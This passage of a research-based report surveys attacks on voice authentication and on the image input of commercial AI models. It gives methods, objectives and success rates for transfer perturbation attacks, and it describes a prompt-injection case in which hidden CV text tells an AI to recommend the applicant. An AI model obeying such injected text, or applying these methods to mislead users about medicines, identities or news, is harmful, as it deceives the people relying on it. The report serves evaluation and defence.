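They therefore targeted the few regular ways in which synthetic speech was known to differ from human speech, because they suspected that countermeasures relied heavily on those differences. Their software removes the differences while keeping the voice and the words. The same alterations work against many countermeasures, so the attacker doesn't need to send trial queries. Each recording takes about four seconds to prepare. Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples in image models to a similar weakness.

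The researchers tested 14 countermeasures, five speaker-verification systems including Voice ID, and speech-to-text services from Google and Microsoft. All the countermeasures were research models, because the commercial providers they contacted never replied. The researchers argue that the best of these models had error rates similar to those of leading commercial products. For the attack, they picked 474 cloned recordings of 48 people by ear from several thousand clones. This selection raises the success rate, although a real attacker could also listen first and discard the bad clones.

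The countermeasures accepted between 2% and 4% of the clones before alteration and between 12% and 66% afterwards. The altered clones also passed speaker verification most of the time. The researchers calculated a 99% success rate within six attempts against the weakest combination of systems.

The attack was less successful over the phone, where the line removes some of the sound. The researchers set up their own call centre on Amazon Connect, then called it and played the same recordings. The most resistant countermeasure accepted 6% of the altered clones, up from 1.5% before alteration, and the others accepted 22% to 57%.

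### The Amazon figures

Voice ID had no countermeasure when the researchers tested it. It accepted 69% of the unaltered clones and 65% of the altered ones, so an attacker would have done slightly better without the new method. These rates depend on the threshold, which the researchers set so that Voice ID wrongly accepted strangers as often as it wrongly rejected genuine speakers. A bank with a stricter threshold would probably have let in fewer clones.

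To estimate how Voice ID would perform with better protection, the researchers combined its results with those of each research countermeasure. Six attempts with unaltered clones would succeed between 1% and 18% of the time, depending on the countermeasure. With altered clones, the range was 10% to 96%. The researchers reported their findings to Amazon, which then added its own countermeasure. They left testing it to future work.

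The university's announcement, University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, gives different figures. In a "recent test" on Amazon Connect, the attack succeeded 10% of the time in one four-second attempt and over 40% of the time in less than 30 seconds. It is unclear whether this test took place before or after Amazon's change. The 10% rate would make more sense with a countermeasure in place, since the rate without one was 65%. Biometric Update's *PhD student uses deepfake to pass popular voice authentication and spoof detection* reports that Kassis got past Amazon's new software, but presents the 10% and 40% as the results that prompted Amazon to add it.

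Biometric Update also attributes the 40% figure to a longer attack. Repeated attempts are a likelier explanation, since preparing six recordings at four seconds each takes 24 seconds. A real caller would have needed more time, because Voice ID listened to 10 seconds of speech per check by default.

### How retries add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

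1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10%, the chance that all six attempts fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the attacker has a 47% chance of getting in. The table shows how the result depends on when the system locks the account. The first row is close to the rate for Voice ID combined with the most resistant countermeasure in the single-model tests, and the last is close to the rate behind the 99% headline figure.

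| Success per attempt | Lockout after 1 | Lockout after 3 | Lockout after 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 57% | 57% | 92% | 99% |

Kassis and Hengartner calculated their six-attempt rates with this formula rather than making six attempts on each account and counting the successes. They defend the assumption that attempts are independent by arguing that an attacker can switch to another cloning tool or other recordings of the victim after each failure.

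The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal, because a system may be fooled by clones of some voices but not others. If clones always succeed for 10% of customers and always fail for the rest, the average success rate is still 10% per attempt, but six attempts succeed no more often than one. If clones succeed 20% of the time for half the customers and never for the other half, six attempts succeed 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, could do better than the 47% expected from independent attempts.

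A lockout also has to last, because a three-attempt limit that resets overnight gives the attacker six attempts in two days. And a limit on each account does little against an attacker willing to rob any customer. An attacker who cloned the voices of 100 customers and made three independent attempts on each account, each with a 10% chance of success, could expect to get into about 27 accounts, though collecting recordings of 100 people would take some work.

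### Later attacks and the end of Voice ID

Kamel and Sood (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, criticise the Waterloo study for relying on cumulative success rates, which they say obscure how well the attack works against stronger defences. They point to the 15.55% rate for Voice ID combined with one of the better countermeasures, which covers six attempts and corresponds to less than 3% per attempt. They also doubt that a modified phone would get past a banking app's security.

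Their own attack needs only 10 seconds of the victim's speech, and they report high success rates against combined systems. But it improves each recording by submitting versions to the target and observing the response, which a lockout is meant to prevent. The Waterloo attack is less likely to succeed on each attempt against good defences, but it stays within the number of attempts a bank allows.

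Attackers may not need to alter the clones. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) recounts how a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a free AI-generated copy of his voice in early 2023, before the Waterloo study appeared. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites security audits in which testers defeated banks' voice checks with widely available cloning tools. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested commercial speaker verification with cloned voices of Mandarin speakers and found that it gave only partial protection. Countermeasures also failed to generalise to kinds of synthetic speech they had not been trained on, so a new cloning tool can have the same effect as a deliberate attack on the countermeasure.

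Amazon closed Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. In its *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025), AWS attributes the decision to "careful consideration" and gives no technical reason. It recommends a rival product from Pindrop, or one-time PINs sent by text message. According to The Stack's *Developers praise AWS as it loudly kills off ten services*, Voice ID was one of about ten services cut in the same round, along with a marketplace for hiring cloud experts.

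In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand attributes the closure to a lack of investment and expertise. Matt Smallman, also a consultant, told Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, that Amazon and Google had sold cheap products without the synthetic speech detection that large banks need. He argues that as clones became harder to detect, the growing risk to the companies' reputations made it easier for them to leave. Even if he is right about cloning in general, that is not evidence that the Waterloo study led Amazon to close the service.

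Businesses still use voice authentication after Amazon's departure from the market. OpenAI advised businesses in 2024 to phase it out, but in 2025 Metro Credit Union, a Massachusetts lender with nearly 200,000 members, announced that it would adopt a system from another provider.

### False matches and locked-out callers

When a false match lets a thief into an account, a refund depends first on whether the bank believes the customer. Even where a bank must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, it may claim that the customer made the call, and it could cite the passed voice check and a recording that sounds like the customer. If the bank does pay the refund, whether it can recover the money from the provider depends on their contract and on liability law. A refund also doesn't undo the disclosure of the customer's address or balance.

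Kassis and Hengartner tested whether people could settle such a dispute by listening. They asked 20 participants to compare pairs of recordings and told them that some were machine-made. When one recording was genuine and the other was an altered clone of the same person, participants judged the speakers to be different 50% of the time, compared with 30% for unaltered clones and 18% for two genuine recordings of one person. The alterations made the clones easier for people to detect, but a bank employee who listened to the call could still easily side with the thief. This also makes the altered clones unusual as adversarial examples, which people are supposed to classify correctly.

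At the researchers' threshold, Voice ID also wrongly rejected 6.45% of genuine recordings. Adding a countermeasure introduces more errors. Over the phone, seven of the countermeasures in the study had error rates between 4% and 11% when distinguishing human speech from unaltered clones.

If rejections were independent, only about one genuine caller in 3,700 would fail three times in a row. But someone with a cold or a bad line will probably fail every time, so a strict lockout keeps affecting the same people. An attacker can also lock a customer out by repeatedly failing the check in their name.

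*A Survey of Threats* points out that locked-out customers usually have to fall back on a PIN, security questions or a conversation with an agent. These are the weaker checks that voice authentication was supposed to replace. Enrolment can depend on them too. AWS's instructions for Voice ID suggested that agents confirm a new caller's identity by asking for their mother's maiden name or a code sent by text. An impostor who knew the maiden name could have enrolled their own voice, and the real customer's voice would then not have matched.

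## Attacks on the image input of current commercial AI models

The services described so far each do one job, such as labelling photographs or comparing voices. A company can now send a picture to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and ask about it in ordinary words. The same model can describe a photograph, judge whether a car looks damaged or recommend one of three watches. An attacker can therefore try to make the model describe an entirely different picture, rather than having to choose a false label from a fixed list.

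### How a language model reads a picture

A language model works with vectors, lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. To let it handle pictures, developers add a second network, the vision encoder, in front of it. Zini, Addad and Kapusta describe the usual design in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026). The encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer based on them and the customer's question. Because the language model never receives the pixels, it cannot distinguish two pictures that produce the same vectors.

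An attacker therefore only has to fool the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked. They took 1,000 random pairs of photographs and computed perturbations on the encoder alone, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. When any wrong description counted as a success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on every model. Making a model describe the other photograph in the pair worked less often, from 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. In one successful attack, a model described a photograph of a military tank as "an ambulance".

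Those researchers could read the encoders' parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs hidden, so attackers use public encoders as substitute models and rely on transfer. They usually choose CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions and exists in many public versions. A perturbation that misleads several versions of CLIP often misleads a hidden encoder too, possibly because of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

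### Making one picture resemble another

Nearly all of these attacks share one objective. The attacker picks a target picture t and looks for a perturbation δ of the original picture x that will

maximise Σ cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where f is a public encoder, the sum runs over all the encoders the attacker uses, and cos is the same measure of similarity that face-recognition services use. The altered picture still looks like x to a person, but its vectors move towards those of t.

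Attacks applied to the whole picture using a single encoder have almost no effect on commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues tested an older attack of this kind, which succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

M-Attack, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, matches parts of pictures instead. It takes a random crop from the altered picture and another from the target, then adjusts the pixels in the first crop to bring the two crops' vectors closer. It repeats this with new crops, typically 300 times. Because every part of the altered picture has to resemble some part of the target, the perturbation picks up the target's details as well as its general subject.

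However, the method wastes much of its computation. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients from successive steps in the area where the two crops overlapped. They expected the gradients to be similar because the pixels were the same, but the cosine similarity between them was almost zero, meaning that each step pushed the pixels in a direction almost unrelated to the last.

The first reason they give is that most modern encoders begin by cutting the picture into a fixed grid of small squares. If a crop starts a few pixels further to the right, every square contains different pixels, and the gradient changes sharply. Even with the target kept fixed, the similarity between gradients fell below 0.1 once two crops shared less than 80% of their area. The second reason is that cropping the target changes the goal. One crop of a beach photograph may contain a dog and the next only sand.

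### Why averaging over crops helps

M-Attack-V2 takes ten crops of the altered picture at each step and averages their gradients. Zhao and colleagues treat each gradient as the sum of a part that all crops share and a part peculiar to one crop:

gₖ = μ + ξₖ

Suppose that for a given pixel the shared part μ is +1 and the peculiar part ξₖ is +3 or −3 with equal probability. A single crop then gives +4 or −2, so it has the wrong sign half the time. Over ten crops, the peculiar parts mostly cancel, and the average has the right sign about 83% of the time. With 100 crops, it almost always does.

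Real crops overlap, so their peculiar parts are not fully independent. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Ten crops cut the variance to 10% of the original if there is no correlation, but only to 19% if the correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, 100 crops only cut it to 11%, so extra crops soon stop justifying the added computing time.

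The new version also keeps the target image almost whole instead of using random pieces of it. For variety, it adds two similar photographs from a public collection as extra targets, which preserves the subject. A running average of past gradients further stabilizes the direction of the attack, and the four versions of CLIP that serve as substitutes divide pictures into squares of different sizes. Together, these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2.

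In a separate run on GPT-6 Astra, the full method succeeded 68% of the time. Removing the averaging over crops lowered this to 57%, and also removing the additional targets lowered it to 49%. Removing the running average made no clear difference on that model.

### Results on GPT-6, Claude, Grok and Gemini

In their main test, Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude, and on the original 100 pairs with a limit of 8 steps.

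| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% | 69% |

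The larger test gives a better estimate of the absolute success rates. M-Attack-V2 succeeded less often in that test on every model tested, but it still outperformed M-Attack. Adding two more public models to the substitutes raised its success rates on the 100 pairs to 73% for GPT-6 Astra and 75% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With a quarter of the budget, the attack succeeded at most 20% of the time on the three GPT-6 models.

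Small differences between these rates mean little. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 60% could easily be off by ten points through chance. The results also varied between runs, and in another test with the same budget, the rate on GPT-6 Luna was 58% instead of 76%.

The attack needs no queries to the target and little equipment. A version that uses less computation, averaging two crops, took about 24 seconds per picture on one high-end gaming graphics card.

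Longer reasoning did not protect the models. On the older GPT-5, the attack succeeded 100% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 99% at the highest. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, sometimes noted odd patterns in the altered pictures but still described the target.

### Finding the parts of a picture that matter

A public encoder may rely on different parts of a picture from the ones the hidden model uses, in which case much of the perturbation is wasted. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy try to correct for this in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). Their attack, VISTA, covers small areas of the picture with a grey square, 40 times in different places, and makes three requests each time. It asks the model for a plain description, then asks whether the target is in the picture, then hints that it is. Each area gets a score

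u = 0.40D + 0.25C + 0.20I + 0.15S

where D is how much the description changes when the square hides that area, C is how far the model reports the target when asked about it, I is how far it does so when given the hint, and S is how far the plain description shifts from the original subject towards the target. The attack then concentrates the perturbation on the areas with the highest scores, using eight public encoders to compute it.

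This takes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries, including one for the untouched picture. The attacker can send them to the target or to an open model, Qwen3-VL. Using the open model means the target receives no queries before the attack. The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs, with the same budget of 16 steps.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
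| VISTA, querying an open model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, querying the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, VISTA's advantage is within the margin of error, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge. Its main achievement is on Claude, where removing the search for important areas cut its success rate from 70% to 19%. Even there, it depends on allowing larger changes to the image. When changes were limited to 8 brightness steps, no attack they tried succeeded more than 5% of the time on Claude.

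M-Attack's results also show that newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this test and 85% of the time on the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Zhao and colleagues' test. For OpenAI's models, its success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. The two teams used different target pictures and judges, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

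### What counts as a success

Both studies used an AI model to judge whether each attack had worked. The model compared the description of the altered picture with that of the target and scored their similarity between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, which was also one of the models they attacked.

A threshold score of 0.3 seems lenient, and the rates fall quickly as the threshold rises. The table shows this drop for VISTA when it queries the target.

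| Minimum score | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Even with its low threshold, the automatic score agrees with human judgment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three people whether 300 of the models' answers matched the intended target. By majority vote, 78% did, compared with 79% by the automatic score, and the two methods agreed on 94% of the answers. So a successful attack usually gets the main subject across, but not the details. Zhao and colleagues also checked the answers for keywords that people had assigned to each target. Only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's answers to M-Attack-V2's pictures contained all the keywords, compared with 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

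People can sometimes see the perturbations. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered, and asked which were which. Participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures at the full perturbation budget and 27% at half of it. They wrongly flagged only 2% and 7% of the unaltered pictures, so they were detecting real changes. "Imperceptible" is too strong a word for the full-budget perturbation, though people who aren't looking for it would presumably notice it less often.

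Ren, Zhao and colleagues used a far smaller budget of 2 brightness steps in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026). They also replaced one word in each picture's caption, then asked the model whether the picture and caption matched. GPT-5 Nano wrongly answered no 35% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 50%, GPT-5.4 56% and GPT-5.5 45%.

These rates are lower than VISTA's 97% on GPT-5, but the two tests measure different things. Here the budget was an eighth as large, and part of the effect came from changes to the caption. The attack could swap in any word, including one that changes the caption's meaning. If "dog" becomes "cat", a model that reports a mismatch is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on smaller open models, changing the caption alone usually did more damage than changing the picture alone. The smallest model's low rate may not be a sign of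 strength, since a model that accepted almost any caption would also score well.

### Wrong answers that a user might act on

An error is more dangerous when it is plausible, because the user is less likely to notice it. Someone who uploads a photograph of skiers and gets a description of a rusty boat will know something has gone wrong. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues looked for plausible errors, using an old and simple attack on public versions of CLIP (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). In most tests, they changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps.

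CLIP also produces vectors for text, so the target can be a phrase. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events, including the first moon landing, to bring their vectors closer to that of "fake news". They then asked six models five times per photograph whether the event was real. A version of Gemini 3 Pro called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%.

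They also altered photographs of ten celebrities to resemble one another, which gave 90 combinations. Four models failed to name the right person 84% to 96% of the time, and named the intended wrong person 22% to 54% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.4 avoided these errors by refusing to identify anyone from the photographs, but they did not refuse consistently. When the researchers altered screenshots of two news articles, both models declined to name the subject of the first. With the second, both models and three others named an unconnected celebrity every time, although the headline gave the right name.

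In one test, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a pregnancy supplement. They then asked six models whether it was safe to take while pregnant. Five answered yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine. The researchers had to allow changes of up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit, because the box has large printed text that the models can read.

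The team treats its success rates as a minimum because a real attacker could test several versions of a picture privately and use the one that works. Zhang and colleagues also consider the upper limit by imagining an attacker who can replace the picture the model receives with any other, while the user still sees the original. Even this attacker could not make a model that can check the news say that a particular billionaire had died today, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But the attacker could post an image of a headline about an unnamed dead billionaire, altered so that the model interprets it as a photograph of a living one, and ask the model "who is it?"

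If a system bases a decision on a photograph alone, an attacker can at best get the decision that some other photograph would have produced. If the system also compares the photograph with a written record, swapping the photograph may not be enough to change the decision.

### Few tests of decisions about people

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing decisions. It covers a new kind of model that returns a choice, a yes-or-no judgment or a score instead of text. Software can act on such an answer directly, so a wrong answer can cause a wrong action.

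Lan and colleagues altered the pictures for 160 multiple-choice questions by at most 8 brightness steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the change. The attack succeeded between 72% and 83% of the time on the three models they used to compute the perturbations, and 40%, 20%, 11% and 7% of the time on four others. They then discarded cases in which outside AI models could no longer find the right answer in the altered picture, because the perturbation might have destroyed the evidence. This reduced the success rates on the four models to between 6% and 32%.

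Transfer was therefore much weaker here than in the tests of descriptions, even though any wrong choice counted as a success. The smaller budget probably explains part of this. It may also be easier to change what a picture seems to be about than to change the answer to a specific question, such as how many objects it contains.

Ordinary damage also caused errors. The researchers made up to 25 versions of each picture, with added noise, blur, compression or similar faults. For 47% of the pictures, the model that had best resisted the attack got at least one version wrong, after the same check. Several versions gave it more chances to fail than a single adversarial picture did, but a company worried about attackers should still first test its system on pictures with ordinary faults.

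These questions asked the models to count objects, pick a button in a screenshot, read a financial table or solve a geometry problem, and none concerned a person. Published attacks on commercial models that check identity documents, assess insurance photographs or screen job applications are hard to find. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) examines models that read documents, which is closer to office work, but it uses watermarks rather than changes too small to see.

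Zhao and colleagues attacked chest X-rays with M-Attack-V2, which succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o, 95% on Gemini 2.5 and 83% on Claude 3.7, all older models. But the targets were the same general photographs as in the main test, so a success meant that the model described something other than a chest X-ray. A doctor would see at once that such a report was wrong. The harmful case would be a model reporting a diseased lung as healthy, and these figures do not show how often an attack could cause that. Diseased and healthy X-rays look alike, so the perturbation has less to change. However, an encoder trained on everyday pictures may barely distinguish them, which would give the attacker little information to guide the perturbation.

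The same gap exists for other decisions, such as insurance claims. A claimant would need a dent in a car to look bigger, or older damage to look new, but the published success rates come from tests of whether an attack can make a model mistake one object for another.

### Hidden instructions are a different attack

A job applicant can put white text on the white background of a CV, telling an AI model to recommend them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model reads the hidden text correctly but follows it as an instruction, when it should only assess it as part of the CV. The CV looks normal to a recruiter, as an image with an adversarial perturbation might, but an adversarial perturbation works by making the model misread its input.

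The perturbations described above contain no instructions. The model does what the customer asked but answers as if the picture showed something else. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse bad requests is therefore irrelevant to these attacks. A model with perfect vision would be immune to the perturbations but could still obey the hidden sentence, and never taking orders from a document would not prevent a model from mistaking one medicine for another.

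Zhang and colleagues note that perturbations used to make a model follow a command or break its rules transfer unreliably between models, while those that change what a model recognises transfer more consistently.

Lan and colleagues tested two kinds of attack, altering the picture and adding an instruction to the question, and found that a model that resisted one did not necessarily resist the other. A model from Perplexity gave wrong answers for only 3.2% of the altered pictures, the lowest rate of the 17 models in that test. When the researchers instead added an instruction to the question, the same model chose the answer they had planted 45.7% of the time.

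## Attacks outside research and the defences open to providers

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, usually from their own accounts. Most of the exceptions, such as the false claims through ID.me, did not use computed perturbations. Knowing whether anyone outside research uses such perturbations would help providers decide whether to pay for defences and regulators decide whether to require them.

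### The case that real attackers have easier options

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that someone could attack only with a change nobody could see. They found no compelling example. Yet more than fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly this attacker, who receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. (One of the critics was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to devise the fast attack.)

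Real attackers have more freedom than researchers usually assume. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will accept a cropped picture or one filmed off a television. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The altered stop sign is a common example in this research, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Where a guard stands beside a face-recognition gate, an impostor would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard to printed glasses that fool only the software.

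For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning model that looks for web pages built to steal passwords and similar information. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that security experts had known about for decades.

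They also argue that researchers measure attackers' effort in the wrong way. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal may well care more about saving days of work than about saving 288 queries.

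*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical case about attacks on software that detects network intrusions, partly on the ground that outsiders cannot query the software. That reason does not apply to prediction APIs, which companies sell for outsiders to query.

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 people who work in industry. Of these, 78% thought attacks with few limits on visible change were more harmful than tiny perturbations, and 98% thought them easier to carry out. Half said that customers had already reported visible attacks. An obvious weakness of the survey is that, before asking for opinions, the researchers showed respondents a visible attack they had just invented, along with its results. The attack lights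 a printed photograph with a coloured bulb so that the system classifies it as a live face. More than half of the respondents, including all the managers, also said that companies should not underestimate tiny perturbations.

### How much the missing incidents prove

The table lists the attacks outside research for which these sources and earlier sections give some detail. All of them used cruder tricks than small computed perturbations.

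| Incident | What the attackers did | Why they had no need to hide a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated video streams | Cropped the picture or filmed a screen | The viewers were on their side |
| Image spam | Made a new picture to carry the advertisement | No original existed |
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Used long-known tricks, in the pages examined | Victims had no earlier version to compare |
| False claims through ID.me, 2020 | Wore masks, used deepfakes or held up photographs | The first check was automatic |
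| A child's age check | Reportedly wore a fake moustache | The check was automatic |

The absence of perturbations from such lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because an incident reaches a public database only after someone has noticed it and written about it. A perturbed photograph looks normal, the API may return a high-confidence answer, and the deployer may not keep the picture. The phishing data have a similar gap. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so they would not have included a page it classified as safe with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers, and Musser and colleagues mention some evidence that hackers have exploited weaknesses in deep-learning systems.

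But fraud also causes losses that banks and benefit agencies investigate. If criminals used perturbations routinely, some investigator would probably have found one by now. The lack of reported incidents is therefore strong evidence against widespread use, but much weaker evidence against occasional use.

The sceptics' argument depends on attacks requiring a lot of resources, so it gets weaker as attacks require fewer. Transfer attacks on current commercial models already need little equipment and no queries to the target. Tremoço and colleagues have published software for ten attacks on face recognition so that defenders can test against them, but attackers can use it too. An attacker also does not need gradients, and could instead make random changes and keep whichever works best (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

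Some uses for almost invisible perturbations have also appeared since 2018, such as LowKey's protected portraits. Zhang and colleagues' altered news photographs mislead readers only if they look ordinary to the readers while the AI model identifies them as something else. Gilmer and colleagues allowed that attackers might benefit from being less noticeable, and in these cases the benefit is large. A provider should expect crude tricks first, and such perturbations mainly where a person will also look at the input.

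### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model itself, so it works against both kinds of black-box attack, those that send many queries and those that transfer from a substitute model. Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks has altered them within a given limit.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives more recent figures from RobustBench, the field's main public ranking. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

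| Test | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best model without the defence, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. Even the best ImageNet model there gets 38% of attacked photographs wrong, at a quarter of the budget that researchers used in their main tests on GPT-6 and Claude. The ranking includes only models that researchers have published, and commercial providers may have better ones.

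The last column exaggerates the cost, because it compares different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, on average. Their average robust accuracy was 46.7%. A rough calculation shows when that exchange is worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary model fails on every attacked image, all errors cost the same, and a is the share of inputs that are attacks. Adversarial training then reduces the total cost only if

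46.7 × a > 8.5 × (1 − a)

which requires a to exceed about 15%. Few services face attacks on that scale. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, however, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%. A bank's identity check might well pass that test, and a photo album would not. The people who bear the extra ordinary errors are also mostly honest users, whom the calculation treats as interchangeable with the bank.

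More computing power is unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness on CIFAR-10. People did not score perfectly either, partly because some attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted.

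Resistance to small changes also does not make a model classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet models on 1,008 generated pictures, each of which two of the models confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each model did no better than chance on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another model. The researchers selected these pictures to be difficult, so the result does not describe ordinary use, but it shows that an attacker who can make a new picture, as a spammer can, may find many errors outside the perturbation budget. In Cao and colleagues' work with a coloured bulb, a model given standard adversarial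 training similarly could barely distinguish live faces from printed ones once the test included coloured pictures.

### Guarantees from certified methods

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of the nine defences a leading conference had accepted that year. Certified methods avoid this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, no matter who computes the perturbation or how many queries they send.

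The best-known method for large models is randomised smoothing. The provider adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p, which must be above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The provider can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

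If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. That would cover a change of almost 148 brightness steps to a single pixel value. But a typical 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a perturbation that changes them all equally reaches a length of 0.58 when each has moved by only 0.4 of a step. The attacks on commercial models changed values by up to 8 or 16 steps, so the guarantee is far too small to cover them. It also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer was wrong to begin with, and the provider has to run the model many times for each query.

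### Cleaning and screening each input

A provider can instead try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture. This can stop an adversarial example made on a substitute model and sent only once. In the 2025 face-recognition challenge organised by Tremoço and colleagues, the winning team blurred each photograph slightly. One impersonation attack computed on a substitute model succeeded 6% of the time against this system. Covering the face with a grid of black lines still prevented a match 71% of the time, since a slight blur does not remove the lines.

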